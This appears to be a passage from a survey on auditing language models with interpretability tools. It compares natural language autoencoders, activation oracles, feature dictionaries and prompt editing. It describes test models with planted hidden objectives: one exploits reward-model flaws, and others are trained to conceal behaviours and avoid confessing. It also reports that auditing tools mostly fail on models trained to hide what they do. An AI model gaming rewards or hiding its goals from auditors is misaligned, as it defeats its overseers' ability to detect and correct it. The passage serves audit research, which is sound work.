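A product update is more like chat training than like training on thousands of documents about cakes, so success on narrowly trained models is weak evidence that a method will work on updates. The same limitation applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which found relevant features in ten models trained in much the same narrow ways. Simply averaging activation differences might have worked as well with much less compute. Any new dictionary method should have to outperform that baseline, preferably on models whose training data included plenty of unrelated text.

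In AuditBench, the agent's success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger version.

### Describing activations in words

An activation oracle needs a question, while a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the second kind from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the error

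$$L = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Natural language autoencoders were tested on a model with a planted objective, based on the one from Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise. The model exploited supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the reason for this behaviour without access to the training data. An SAE trained on the same general text did not reliably help in any set-up. It had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

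In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the planted documents. An SAE evidently needs enough text about a concept to learn a feature for it. The verbaliser had the advantage of starting as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned the concept. But a version trained on a later layer didn't reveal the objective, so the auditor has to choose the layer well with this method too.

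The main drawback is that the descriptions contain many false statements. A description of a text about Korean history may name a king whom the text never mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't penalise such additions. Including the king's name doesn't increase the loss if the reconstructor produces the same vector without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that claims are more reliable when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

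Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't necessarily make its descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

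Bazzani and Mossing also showed that the descriptions can reveal things a model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging an author's age group or native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor should therefore check what a stronger model can infer from the transcript before using a verbaliser.

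Activation oracles have similar problems. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list false and vague answers among the main problems, and their improved training made the oracles easier to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained further on activations from a model with a hidden concept can become unable to detect that concept. Confidence scores help a little by letting an auditor read the likelier answers first. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones at least 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

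An auditor may not need a new verbaliser for every fine-tuned copy of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 fine-tuned copies that researchers had trained to conceal a word. The verbalisers' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

For a broad screen, however, a dictionary takes much less computation. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in the 100-million-token corpus that Jiralerspong and Bricken used would require 50 billion tokens of output. They needed about 500,000 queries to explain and score a whole dictionary, and the features could then be measured on any text with little computation. A dictionary also gives an auditor a fixed list of candidates to sample at random, to estimate what the screen missed.

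Auditors can also use descriptions for causal tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's activations partway through a poem, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made matching changes throughout. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then steered the model with the difference between them. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. An auditor can therefore get a steering vector from an edited description as well as from a feature, though a feature's vector comes from the dictionary and doesn't require an accurate description.

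### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on odd behaviors that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

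The researchers collected over a thousand such experiments for each model. They asked another AI system to predict, from the original conversation, whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use SAE features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, they changed AUROC, a measure of how well the predictor ranked true claims above false ones, by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting tested. Changing the predictor model or the instructions didn't help either.

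One plausible reason for the contrast with planted behaviours is that a feature for a hidden word, such as "moon", looks out of place on an unrelated prompt, while features for "max" and "min" reveal nothing new because those names are already in the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

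The predictor wasn't allowed to steer the model, because that would have been too close to running the experiment. The result therefore counts against drawing causal conclusions from explanations alone, which screen-and-verify auditing already avoids. The study also started from behaviours someone had noticed, whereas a feature screen is meant to find new ones.

Editing prompts is a strong alternative to steering, and its results apply to the model as people use it. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 per investigation in their most thorough runs, excluding the cost of running the audited model. But their system investigated only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so it would miss rarer ones.

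### Which method suits which audit

None of these comparisons gave an auditor the full workflow of a risk screen followed by steering. The missing test would be easy to run on the models that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. An auditor could compare the outputs of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek on a few thousand ordinary prompts and see whether the difference in copyright refusals appears. If it does, comparing outputs could have found the best example of an unexpected discovery from features with much less effort.

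Searching features has the clearest advantage when the auditor doesn't know which prompts would reveal the problem. An output comparison can't find Qwen's political censorship if none of the prompts mention China. A dictionary trained on a large corpus may still contain a feature for it, and steering with that feature can then show its effect on almost any prompt.

This advantage depends on the corpus containing texts that activate the feature. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and no internal tool helped the agent find this. The internal tools that read activations used 50 general prompts, which probably didn't activate whatever was responsible. Having the model write messages as if it were the user worked much better, because it invented users from Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs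 on the models with milder training against confession.

The costs of features are more certain. The auditor needs the model's weights and has to train and explain a dictionary, perhaps several times because of the instability between runs that Barez and colleagues also list among the known failures of SAEs. These costs make sense for some audits but not others:

| Situation | Where to start | What internal methods can add |
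|---|---|---|
| An outside tester can only send prompts | Compare outputs, then use generated prompts | Nothing without access to the weights |
| A developer is about to release an update | Compare outputs on ordinary conversations | Features whose activity has changed, especially on sensitive subjects |
| A model has had narrow fine-tuning, and the original is available | Average the activation differences | A difference SAE or Delta-Crosscoder if the traces are weak |
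| One transcript shows strange behaviour | Edit the prompt and sample again | Descriptions of activations for ideas, and steering if no edit can isolate the cause |
| Two downloadable models come from different makers | Compare outputs | A crosscoder, for subjects the prompts may have missed |
| A developer has to monitor millions of conversations | Track selected features | Descriptions of activations in the flagged passages |

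Models that have learned to conceal their behaviour are the hardest to audit. On the AuditBench models that were trained on conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, auditors did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than by chatting alone, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who found nothing in such a model, with or without using features, would have little reason to call it safe.
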